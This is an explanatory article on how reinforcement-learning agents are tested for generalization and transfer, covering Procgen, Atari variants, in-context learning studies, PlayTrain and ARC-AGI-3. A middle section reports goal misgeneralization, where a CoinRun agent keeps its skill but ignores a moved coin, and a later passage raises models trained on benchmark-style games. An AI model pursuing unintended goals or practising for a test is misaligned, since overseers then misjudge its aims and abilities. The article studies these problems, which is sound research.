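Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels at the hard setting or 200 at the easy setting, then testing on the full range of levels without further training. The software has about 4 billion level numbers, so the test will almost never include a level from training. The generalization gap is the agent's return on its training levels minus its return on unseen ones.

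Cobbe et al. trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each, to find out how many levels an agent needs to generalize. In almost every game, agents with small training sets did much better on those levels than on new ones. In some games the gap closed only with about 10,000 levels. According to OpenAI's announcement of the release, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), an agent needs 500 to 1,000 levels before it can generalize at all. The standard training set is therefore kept small so that better methods have room to show an improvement.

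In many games, a larger training set also raised the return on the training levels. This is unusual in machine learning, where a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a varied set works as a curriculum, because what the agent learns on one level helps it with others. They also found that in some games the gap between training and test returns was small only because the agents played badly on both sets of levels, so testers should report both returns as well as the gap.

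In another experiment, the levels always came in the same order. Each episode began on the first level, the agent moved on whenever it completed one, and the episode ended when it failed. Atari games work roughly this way. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games but rarely got past the 20th. When the researchers put the levels in random order, the agents failed almost completely, showing that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

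This result matters for tests that remove actions in games that always start the same way. An agent that has memorized a route will probably fail when it loses an action, but it might fail just as badly if the tester moved its starting point. Testers can check for memorization by first running the agent on an unfamiliar level with all of the agent's actions available.

Network size also affects results on Procgen. The small network that researchers often use for Atari almost completely failed to train, while larger networks learned faster and generalized better.

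### What the standard score leaves out

The standard protocol trains a separate agent for each game, so the score doesn't measure transfer between games. The agent also has the same 15 actions throughout training and testing, so Pan and colleagues had to define their own action sets to test added and removed actions in BigFish.

The test levels look different from the training levels, but their drawings come from the same pool. Suppose a game has 50 equally likely backgrounds. The chance that a particular background never appears in 200 training levels is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. The agent has therefore practised with nearly all of them, and a test level mostly shows it familiar drawings in a new arrangement. This objection motivated the US Army Research Lab's *Procgen OOD Benchmark*, an extension of Procgen. According to its documentation, standard test levels come from the same distribution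 as the training levels, and testers have no direct way to test one ability in isolation.

### Changing only the drawings

A tester could separate the effects of layout and drawings by running the same levels with two sets of drawings. The table shows invented average returns for one agent.

| Layouts | Familiar drawings | New drawings |
|---|---|---|
| From training | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Unseen | 8.0 | 7.0 |

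With familiar drawings, the agent scored 1.5 points lower on unseen layouts than on the training layouts. New drawings lowered its score by 2 points on the training layouts but only 1 point on unseen layouts, possibly because the agent had learned to recognize some training levels by their backgrounds and repeat a memorized route. New drawings would remove that cue. The agent had no memorized route for unseen layouts, so the 1-point drop is the better measure of visual adaptation.

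Procgen's code has most of the features required for this test. Its PyPI page lists switches that turn the backgrounds black, restrict a game to one visual theme, replace the drawings with plain rectangles, or replace them with randomly generated images. Testers choose the level numbers separately. EnvPool, another package that includes the games, has the same switches.

The documentation doesn't guarantee that a level keeps its layout when a switch changes. If the program used one stream of random numbers for everything, skipping the choice of background could alter every later choice, including the positions of platforms. Because the games are deterministic, replaying the same actions in both versions would reveal any such change.

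Three of the four switches simplify the picture instead of redrawing it, and plain rectangles may hide information that the original drawings showed. The fourth, which uses randomly generated images, comes closer to creating a new appearance. A tester could also train agents on black backgrounds and a single theme, then test them with the full variety of backgrounds and themes.

The Army lab's extension can instead withhold a chosen share of the backgrounds, player figures or enemy figures during training, and 14 of the 16 games support at least one of these options. In the documentation's example, an agent trains on unlimited levels with about half the backgrounds. Since the agent can't memorize unlimited layouts, a lower test score would suggest that the new backgrounds caused the drop. But the test uses all the backgrounds, and about half of them are familiar, so the average score would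 understate the drop. An agent that earned 8 points with familiar backgrounds and 4 with new ones would average about 6, a drop of 2 points instead of 4. The lab has not yet published results.

In *C-Procgen*, Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) made over 200 settings of the original games adjustable, including the player's speed and jumping ability. Weakening a jump provides the intermediate steps that Biagiola and Tonella's search for an adaptation frontier requires, although it does not remove the action. Tan and colleagues offer no standard test and warn that results from different settings will be hard to compare.

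### Test scores since 2020

Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, report on a 2020 competition that used Procgen. Participants submitted training programs instead of trained agents. The organizers ran the ten finalists' programs on the 16 public games and 4 hidden ones. Each program trained a new agent for every game, so the hidden games tested the programs, not an agent's ability to transfer its skills.

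Each agent had 8 million training steps and was limited to two hours on one GPU. The table gives selected average scores on Procgen's normalized scale, taking the best of three trials.

| Team | Trained on 200 levels | Trained on unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|
| TRI (winner) | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| MSRL | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| three_thirds | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Organizers' PPO baseline | 0.20 | 0.37 |

MSRL came second on 200 levels using ordinary PPO with a penalty on large weights and careful tuning, so a weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is. The team three_thirds did slightly better than MSRL with unlimited levels but much worse with 200, so learning a game quickly and generalizing from few levels are partly separate abilities.

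Progress since then is hard to summarize in one figure because papers run the test differently. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the easy setting with 200 training levels. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 500 hard levels, but only 8 of the games and a quarter of the usual training steps. The generalization gap remains, and *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes PPO's training and test returns as significantly different in every game.

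*Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports a result for all 16 games. Its agent represents what it sees in a curved space, which has more room for branching possibilities than ordinary space. After 25 million steps, the agent's interquartile mean on test levels was 0.40, compared with 0.35 for an agent with an ordinary network and the same other improvements. These figures aren't directly comparable with the competition winner's 0.61, because Klein and colleagues set 0 at the return of random play, use a different kind of average, and don't pick the best of three trials.

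Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, changed PPO's critic, a network that estimates future return during training. They gave the critic the identity of the level being played, but did not give it to the policy. After training on 200 levels, the better of their two main versions had an average return 40.8% higher than the ordinary agent's on 600 unseen levels.

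That percentage is relative to their own baseline, and the absolute returns were often low. In CoinRun, the return rose from 5.76 to 6.80, or from 0.15 to 0.36 on Procgen's scale. The improved agents scored below 0 in 7 of the 16 games with the constants for easy levels, and in 5 with the constants for hard levels. A score below 0 means they did worse than Cobbe and colleagues' agent that couldn't see the screen. How an agent picks its actions may partly explain this. One competition team found that an agent that always took its most probable action could get stuck when a wrong action left it where it was, whereas a blind agent that moves at random may reach the goal by chance.

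### The agent that runs past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can keep its skill in a changed game but use it to pursue the wrong goal. A low return from such an agent would still count as a lack of skill in all these scores.

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, far more than agents usually need to close the generalization gap. The only reward was 10 points for the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

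*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, which indicates how often a player hits the coin just by passing, collected it in 55.50%, so the trained agent's result is little evidence that it was aiming for the coin. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have had this small advantage because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

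An adaptation score can hide this problem. Suppose a random agent collects the coin in 5% of levels and a reference agent, trained with moved coins, collects it in 95% (both figures are invented). The tested agent's score is then

(59.13 − 5) / (95 − 5) = 0.60

which looks like fairly good adaptation. With the passing-by baseline as the zero point instead, the score is

(59.13 − 55.50) / (95 − 55.50) = 0.09

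The first score mostly measures how well the agent gets through levels, while the second better measures whether it goes after the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was moving right or towards the end wall, which always stood beside the coin. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The critic, however, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. A tester therefore can't rely on an agent's value estimates to find out what its policy pursues.

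They offer a formal definition as well. Let τ be the path an agent takes through the changed game. The definition compares two average probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × w(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × w(d), summed over fixed rules of behaviour d

The weights w are how plausible each goal or rule was before anyone saw the path. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the return is low but p_agent is larger than p_device on average, so the path looks more like pursuing some goal than behaving aimlessly. In a 20×20 grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a random path. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games. A simpler check is to count separately how often the agent gets the coin, reaches the end without it, dies or runs out of time.

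It is debatable whether the agent made a mistake, because running to the end and collecting the coin earned the same reward during training, which gave it no reason to favour either goal. More varied training largely fixes the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere. A reference agent trained with moved coins therefore has information the tested agent never had, which explains part of the difference between them.

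The same ambiguity can affect a visual test. In a version of Maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. If a tester recoloured the flag in the platform game and gave its old colour to a harmless rock, an agent could cross every pit and still stop at the rock. Its return would drop as if it had lost the ability to play, even though it had only pursued the wrong target.

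## Transfer between games that share action concepts

To test transfer between games, researchers train an agent on some games and measure whether what it learned about an action helps in a game it has never played. In CoinRun, for example, an agent learns to jump over gaps and saws. Ninja looks different, with bombs instead of saws and a mushroom instead of the coin, but it also requires jumping between ledges. If the agent learned when jumping is useful, and not only which button to press in front of a gap, its practice in CoinRun should help it play Ninja.

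Procgen's standard protocol trains a separate agent for each game, so it can't test transfer between games that share action concepts. A tester has to choose training and held-out games, list the action concepts in each, and state the adaptation budget. Listing the concepts takes some care because the games' labels are a poor guide to them.

### What the same button does in five games

The table matches three of Procgen's 15 shared labels to abilities that Cobbe and colleagues describe. Cobbe and colleagues don't say which label triggers which ability, so a tester should confirm the matches by pressing each button in the running game.

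| Game | "Left" | "Up" | "D" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Run left | Jump | Nothing |
| Ninja | Run left | Charge a jump | Throw a star |
| CaveFlyer | Turn the ship | Fly forward | Fire the laser |
| Dodgeball | Move left | Move up | Throw a ball |
| Maze | Move left | Move up | Nothing |

"Up" makes the character jump in two of these games and take an ordinary step in two others. In CaveFlyer, it pushes the ship in the direction it is pointing, which may be down. An agent that learned in CoinRun to back away from an enemy by pressing "left" would only turn its ship if it pressed "left" in CaveFlyer.

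A shared action concept can work differently in two games. A jump in Ninja gets stronger if the player charges it over several steps, while the rabbit in Jumper can jump a second time in mid-air. In Dodgeball, the player can throw only in the direction it is facing. In Plunder, where the player fires cannonballs at pirate ships, every shot moves the game's timer forward, so an agent that learned to fire constantly in another game would run out of time sooner. Because of these differences, some pairs of games are likely to produce negative transfer, in which earlier training makes the agent worse at the new game.

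The table also shows that whenever "D" has a function in these five games, it throws or fires something. An agent could therefore do fairly well in a new shooting game by habitually pressing "D" whenever something hostile is ahead. Its score would look the same as that of an agent that had worked out which button shoots.

### Separating a concept from other skills

Comparing the trained agent with one that starts from scratch shows whether earlier training helped, provided both have the same network and algorithm and get the same amount of practice in the new game. But a difference between them could come from many things besides the shared action concept. For example, the trained agent's network may already be good at picking out objects, or the agent may have learned that rewards tend to be on the right.

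Shuffling the labels shows how much of the benefit of transfer depends on particular buttons. The tester reassigns the buttons in the new game, so that jump might move from "up" to "D", and keeps the new assignment for the whole test. A random shuffle of 15 labels leaves jump where it was one time in 15, so the tester should check that it has moved and repeat the test with several shuffles. Any demonstrations the agent learns from must also use the shuffled labels.

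Even an agent that understands jumping can't know which button now makes it jump without demonstrations or practice, so the shuffled test makes sense only if the agent can learn in context or be fine-tuned. The test is also of little use for an agent whose output layer has just been replaced with a random one, as in Karttunen and colleagues' Doom experiment, because that agent has no learned button assignments to disrupt. The same is true of Headless-AD, which never learns fixed action labels.

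The remaining comparison is between pairs of games that share an action concept and pairs that don't. Suppose a tester trains some agents on a platform game with jumping and others on a version without jumping, where bridges cross the gaps. Both groups then practise for a million steps in a new game. The table gives invented adaptation scores.

| Earlier training | New game with jump | Same game, labels shuffled | New game without jump |
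|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Game without jump | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Game with jump | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

Training on the game without jumping raises the score in a new game with jumping by 0.15, which must come from general skills. Training on the game with jumping instead raises it by another 0.25. When the new game has no jumping, this extra gain is only 0.02, so little of the 0.25 comes from the game with jumping being better practice in general, and about 0.23 is specific to jumping.

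When the labels are shuffled so that jump moves to another button, agents that trained with jump still have an advantage of 0.20, which is most of their original advantage. This would be expected if they had learned what jumping is for. If the advantage had disappeared, they would probably have learned only to press a certain button near gaps. Agents that start from scratch score the same in both cases because they haven't yet learned what any label does.

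The bridges let both groups of agents learn that gaps are dangerous. If the game without jump had no gaps, the comparison would mix knowledge of jumping with knowledge of gaps. No pair of games will be matched perfectly, so it is better to repeat the comparison with several concepts and pairs of games than to run one pair many times.

### Learning a new Procgen game from demonstrations

In the best-known experiment with held-out Procgen games, *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning* (Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues, 2023) trained a single transformer on 12 of the 16 games and tested it on the other four: Climber, Ninja, Jumper and Plunder. The transformer's weights stayed fixed during the test, and it learned about each new game only from demonstrations placed in its input.

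To produce the training data, the researchers trained a PPO agent on each game and recorded its play on 10,000 levels. They joined several recordings of the same level into one long sequence and trained the transformer to predict the PPO agent's next action at every step. The earlier recordings in a sequence show how to play the level, so the transformer can use them to improve its predictions. The researchers call this repetition of a level within a sequence "trajectory burstiness".

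In the test, the model received demonstrations of a level in a new game and then played that level. Sticky actions, with a probability of 0.2, stopped it from simply repeating the recorded actions. The researchers trained the model with three seeds and ran five episodes on each of 100 levels.

They compared it with two simpler methods. The "hashmap" looks for the current screen in the demonstrations and copies the expert's action if it finds an exact match. In behavioural cloning, a transformer learns to imitate the expert from single episodes, so training never teaches it to use one episode to play another. The transformer received either no demonstration or one.

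The full model's returns rose as it got more demonstrations. It beat behavioural cloning in the new games and generally beat the hashmap, although the hashmap was about as good in Plunder. Raising the probability of a repeated action to 0.3 didn't change this pattern. The paper describes tests with one to seven demonstrations, but that range also covers a second set of tasks in MiniHack, a dungeon world based on the game NetHack. The Procgen tests probably used at most four demonstrations, because each sequence held only four or five episodes, including the one being played.

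In a MiniHack experiment, training a transformer on sequences of several episodes instead of single episodes improved transfer to a new task. Researchers trained one transformer each way on a task with six connected rooms, then tested both in a labyrinth with one demonstration. The model trained on single episodes had an average return of −0.32, and the model trained on sequences had 0.78. However, all the MiniHack tasks used the same eight compass directions, so each action label kept its meaning and the models never had to infer it.

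### What the demonstrations give away

These results are good evidence that a model with fixed weights can use demonstrations of an unfamiliar game, but much weaker evidence that it carries over a concept such as jumping. The demonstrations came from the same level the model then played, and the hashmap would play perfectly if the game never interfered with its actions. The model could succeed by finding a similar moment in a demonstration and pressing the same button, without connecting that button to anything it learned in CoinRun.

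The paper's formal definition gives the training and test games the same action set, but its introduction lists actions among the things that differ between them. The two descriptions are consistent if the definition refers to action labels and the introduction refers to action concepts.

Raparthy and colleagues didn't shuffle the action labels. If the labels were shuffled and the demonstrations relabelled to match, a model that learned what each button does from the demonstrations should still perform well, while one that relied on what it learned in the training games should do worse. Shuffling might hurt their model, since it hurt the original version of Algorithm Distillation, which also learned from sequences with fixed labels.

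The choice of games would suit a test of concepts quite well. Three of the four held-out games (Climber, Ninja and Jumper) are platform games, and CoinRun is the closest match among the 12 training games. A tester could retrain the model without CoinRun and see whether its returns fall in those three games but not in Plunder, the fourth. The tester could also train other models without the shooting games, to see whether returns fall in Plunder but not in the platform games. Demonstrations from other levels would also help, because the model could no longer copy a route.

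A model can learn from its demonstrations and still get low returns. In eight MiniHack tasks, Raparthy and colleagues recorded how often the model chose the demonstrated action when it reached a state from the demonstration. In one task, the player sees a clue at the start of a corridor and later has to choose among four paths. The model usually copied the right action there but still had low returns, because a single mistake could leave it unable to recover. Platform games with deadly gaps are similar, so testers should record where an agent presses jump as well as how far it gets.

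In two large mazes, by contrast, the model did well but rarely copied the demonstration. It had trained on a smaller maze and apparently relied on what it learned there. Demonstrations were available in both cases, so only the measure of copying shows whether the model used them.

### Learning a new Procgen game by trial

*Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (Schmied, Paischer and colleagues, 2024) used the same 12 training games and four held-out games but gave its agent, RA-DT, no demonstrations, so the agent had to improve from its own attempts. RA-DT stores each finished episode in an external memory, which starts empty in each new game. As it plays, it searches the memory for short stretches of play that resemble its current situation, preferring those from episodes with high returns, and uses them to choose its next action.

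This worked well in small grid worlds. In a dark room of 10 by 10 squares with a hidden goal, RA-DT reached nearly the best possible score within 40 episodes. In Procgen, neither RA-DT nor the three methods it was compared with improved over 30 episodes. The table gives average returns in the held-out games, and its last row averages the normalized scores.

| Game | RA-DT | Decision Transformer | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer |
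|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ninja | 1.89 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plunder | 2.39 | 2.00 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Jumper | 4.33 | 3.33 | 2.78 | 2.00 |
| Normalized average | −0.08 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.26 |

The paper calls the normalized scores "human-normalized", but they match Procgen's usual scale for easy levels. All four methods therefore did worse on average than an agent that can't see the screen. RA-DT's lead is also uncertain, since its return in Ninja was 1.89 ± 2.71 with three seeds.

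RA-DT's normalized average was 0.39 on the levels it had trained on, 0.17 on new levels of the same games and −0.08 in the held-out games. Because its score had already fallen by more than half on new levels, its poor result in the held-out games is partly a failure to generalize within a game. Someone who tested only the held-out games might mistake this for a failure to transfer concepts.

This result is consistent with the 2023 one, because the two agents had very different information. An expert's demonstration shows a complete solution, but an agent that scores 0 in every attempt at Climber has no successful attempt in its memory to build on. The training data differed too. Schmied and colleagues recorded agents that had trained on 200 levels of each game, compared with 10,000 in the earlier study, and their recordings included poor play from early in training.

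They suggest several reasons for the lack of improvement. A model trained to predict the next action doesn't learn whether that action was a good one, so it may repeat its own mistakes. Twelve games may also be too few for a model to learn how to learn a new one. Next, they propose filling the memory with demonstrations. Doing this on Procgen would show whether the missing demonstrations explain the difference between the two studies.

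### Transfer between variants of an Atari game

Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, used more closely related games, the selectable variants on Atari cartridges. They tested all 32 variants of Space Invaders, all 24 of Breakout and all 16 of Freeway. In Space Invaders, for example, the aliens can be invisible and their bombs can zigzag or fall faster. All agents had the full list of 18 actions, so the action labels matched across variants.

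The researchers first trained a version of the Rainbow algorithm on each variant for 200 million steps to obtain reference agents. They then took agents trained on the basic game and tested them on the other variants, both without retraining and after 10 million steps of fine-tuning. They also trained other agents from scratch for 10 million steps, which provides the comparison that a transfer test needs.

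In most variants, the agents fine-tuned for 10 million further steps did better than both the agents that started from scratch and those that got no retraining, so both the earlier training and the fine-tuning helped. But the benefit varied widely, and the effects of combined changes weren't predictable from the effects of each change alone. In Space Invaders, the switch that widens the player's cannon, making it easier to hit, had the largest effect on agents without retraining. It doesn't change the buttons or the aim of the game.

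In "Timed Breakout", where the ball behaves as usual but the screen shows the time instead of the score, some agents scored far above 100% of the reference return without any retraining. Agents trained from scratch on that variant did surprisingly badly, so the high percentages partly reflect weak reference agents. The researchers also reported the best three agents from a range of settings for each variant, which may make the results somewhat optimistic.

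Another variant was often a better starting point than the basic game. Rusu and colleagues tested every trained agent on every other variant of its game. For each variant, they picked the three best-performing agents from other variants and used one of the three at random in each episode. The median result was over 40% of the reference return in all three games, better than starting from the basic game. But finding the best three requires playing the new variant with many agents, so a tester should count those episodes in the adaptation budget.

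Since the variants share their graphics, labels and most of their rules, the study can't isolate the effect of a shared concept, but it does give a rough idea of what to expect from harder tests. If agents lose much of their skill when "fire" keeps its button and meaning, a low score in a new game is poor evidence that the meaning of "fire" was the problem. Some Breakout variants add an ability, such as catching the ball or steering it in flight, and would be good for testing the effect of one new concept.

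### Writing games for the test

Researchers in 2022 and 2023 had to work with existing games. *PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write new ones. A user describes a game in a short prompt, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes it as a single JavaScript file. The first collection contains copies of 24 games, eight from Atari and all 16 from Procgen.

By default, every game has the same eight actions: do nothing, left, right, up, down, "D", left with "D", and right with "D". The software turns each action into key presses before the game receives it. A separate settings file lists the actions, so a tester could shuffle the labels without changing the game.

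Users can also ask for variants of a game. Some of the paper's examples change a game's numbers, such as Breakout with three balls, and others change only its appearance, such as the ice game Frostbite moved to a jungle. In a variant of Flappy Bird, the actions stay the same, but the bird has to drop through a hoop instead of flying between obstacles. This is close to a concept test, because the agent has to use a familiar movement for a new purpose. A tester could also request two versions of a platform game, one with a jump action and one with bridges.

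The published experiments train agents on the games and their variants separately and don't measure transfer between games. But the software is fast enough to make such comparisons practical. On a machine with four GPUs, it trains agents with the larger of two standard networks at about 350,000 steps per second, so a run of 200 million steps takes under ten minutes. Filling the invented table of nine scores, with ten seeds for each, would require 90 runs in the new games and 20 in the two training games, which would take about 17 hours even at 200 million steps per run.

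An automatic check confirms that each game runs and that the same actions always produce the same images. It doesn't test whether a player can finish the game or whether "D" does what the prompt asked for. Truong and colleagues rely on human players to find such problems, and a tester building matched pairs would have to do the same.

### Unfamiliar games with numbered actions

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on games designed to be unfamiliar. According to documentation from its developer, ARC Prize, all the games use the same interface, with a reset command and seven actions, ACTION1 to ACTION7. Each game allows only some of these actions. ACTION6 also needs a screen position, and the interface doesn't show which positions have an effect.

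In ARC-AGI-3, the agent is told after every move which actions are available, and human players see the same information as highlighted buttons. The agent therefore never has to discover that a button has stopped working, as it would if actions were removed without notice. It still has to work out what the buttons do in each game, so ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can find the concept behind each action's label.

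Scores rose quickly in 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), reported that people could solve all the games, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

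GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on the two setups differ by almost 30 points. It is behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup, so a ranking that mixed the two setups would put the models in the wrong order. A September 2026 survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, reports a larger difference between interfaces, with a result of 9.0% in real time and 75.0% with the game paused. If enemies keep moving while a model works out its next action, a low score may reflect its speed more than its understanding of the game. Testers should use the same setup for all models and report whether the game waits for each action.

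The survey also distinguishes between held-out maps, modes and games. New maps correspond to Procgen's unseen levels, and new modes to the Atari variants. Only a new game tests whether an action concept still applies when the rules, goals and graphics all change, but a failure there also has the most possible explanations. Testing an agent on all three shows more clearly where its skill fails, as RA-DT's falling scores illustrate.

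### Adaptation or prior exposure

The Procgen transformer was trained on 12 known games, so the researchers could be sure that Ninja was new to it. This is harder to check for a model trained on vast amounts of text, images and code. Its training may have included a guide to the game, the game's source code, or practice on very similar games. PlayTrain's 24 copies of well-known games would be a poor test for such a model, which might recognize Breakout from a single picture.

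ARC-AGI-3's games reduce this problem because they are new. The models available in March had already trained on a great deal of text about games, yet they scored under 1%. General knowledge of games was evidently not enough, so the models of November must have had something more.

They may have become better at exploring an unfamiliar game and remembering what they found. Their developers may also have trained them on games in the same style, since the format had been public for months. ARC Prize's *List Available Actions* shows how to load one of the games, "ls20", with a few lines of code. Such training can help even if it includes none of the games used in the official scoring. It could teach a model to try each numbered action once and compare the pictures, which is a useful skill but one practised for this kind of test. The final scores fit both explanations.

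A model's prior exposure also affects how its score should be interpreted. If it has memorized the solution to a particular game, its score is not evidence of adaptation. If it knows that characters in games can often jump, and works out that ACTION1 makes this one jump, it has transferred a concept, as people do. Truong and colleagues gave 20 people 100 seconds with each of eight games and told them only about the controls. One of the two kinds of agent they tested needed 81 million steps to match the average person at CoinRun, and the other never did. It would be odd to count prior knowledge against a model but not against the participants, who had presumably known what jumping is for since childhood.

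A tester can look for adaptation during the test. Suppose a model scores 0.2 on its first attempt at a game and 0.8 on its fifth, but stays near 0.2 if the tester erases its record of the earlier attempts. The improvement then comes from experience in that game. A model that scores 0.8 on its first attempt is harder to interpret, because it may have learned the game before the test or within its first few moves. Its early actions help distinguish these cases. If the tester has shuffled the action numbers, even a model that learned the game beforehand has to try some of them before it can play well.

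Games that break familiar conventions would be a stronger check. In Dubey and colleagues' redrawn platform game, misleading pictures more than tripled the time people needed. A tester could write a game in which coins are deadly and jumping uses up health. A model that relies on what usually happens in games should start badly, and the number of attempts it takes to recover would measure how well it adapts.
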